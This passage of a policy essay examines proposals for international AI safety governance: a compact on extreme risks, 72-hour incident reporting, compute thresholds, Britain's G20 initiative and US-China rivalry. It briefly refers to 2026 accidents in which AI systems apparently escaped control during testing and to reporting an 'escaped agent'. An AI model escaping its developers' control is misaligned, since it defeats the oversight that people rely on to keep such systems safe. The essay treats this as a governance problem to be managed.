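The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposes a narrower Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, limited to cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues for the compact on the grounds that governments that agree on little else are already writing similar rules. South Korean rules and a Chinese standards framework both single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations or more, and California and New York require developers to report serious incidents. The compact would align these rules around a common threshold, tests before release and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents.

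The 72-hour deadline would have helped Australia. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in by 12 August, so notice would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the email arrived. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found out. The GCSP article compares 72 hours with practice in nuclear power and public health, but both fields require faster notice. The nuclear accident treaty requires it immediately, and the health regulations allow 24 hours after an assessment, even though software can spread faster than radiation or a virus.

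The other two elements need more work. Developers increasingly improve models after the main training run, so a count of training calculations may miss a dangerous model. Most of the 2026 accidents happened during testing before release, so a compact that required more tests without rules for containing them could cause more accidents. According to the GCSP article itself, loss of control is the most debated of the four risks and the hardest to define.

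Britain's proposal starts from the risk of losing control of AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 the leaders of AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. The next day Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", to be agreed during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should be kept out of the hands of bad actors.

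The G20 includes the United States, China and large developing countries, and it is small enough to negotiate. AISI can also help other governments, because it has tested leading American models and Burnham has promised to share its expertise. However, the G20 works by consensus, so a single reluctant member can weaken the text. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing". A coalition without the United States and China could set up a good warning system for its members, but it could not restrain the laboratories most likely to need it.

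Britain also has a credibility problem. It refused to sign in Paris, and the government now wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It would be asking other countries to make developers report accidents before it had passed such a law itself.

### When the common danger gets two headquarters

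China has been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. None was Western and few were African. Beijing presents the organization as a way to help poorer countries build their own AI. Experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues thought it was more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

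The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories working on chip and mineral supply chains. Several of the same experts feared that the two together would encourage governments to see AI as a contest between two camps. Neither deals mainly with loss of control, so for now the harm is indirect. A country that depends on Chinese models and Chinese training may hesitate to tell a Western institute that one of those models has misbehaved, and the reverse is just as likely.

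AI safety proposals can become part of the rivalry between the United States and China. In a September essay, Amodei called for slower AI development for safety's sake and said that pacing it globally would require cooperation with China, but he also urged Washington to keep the best chips out of Chinese hands. As ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) recounts, China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering", and the Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Asia Times quotes a Chinese columnist who thinks the United States wants global AI rules to keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. Amodei may have been entirely sincere about the danger, but to Beijing, a plan that requires China to cooperate while falling further behind looks like competition.

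The rivalry probably does the least damage where a country gains by doing what others do. Barrett's classification puts common standards in this group, and they need little enforcement. California and New York have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, and the OECD has a classification that others could adopt. If the Shanghai organisation and the Western institutes used the same form for reporting an escaped agent, a network operator in Jakarta could act on a notice from either.
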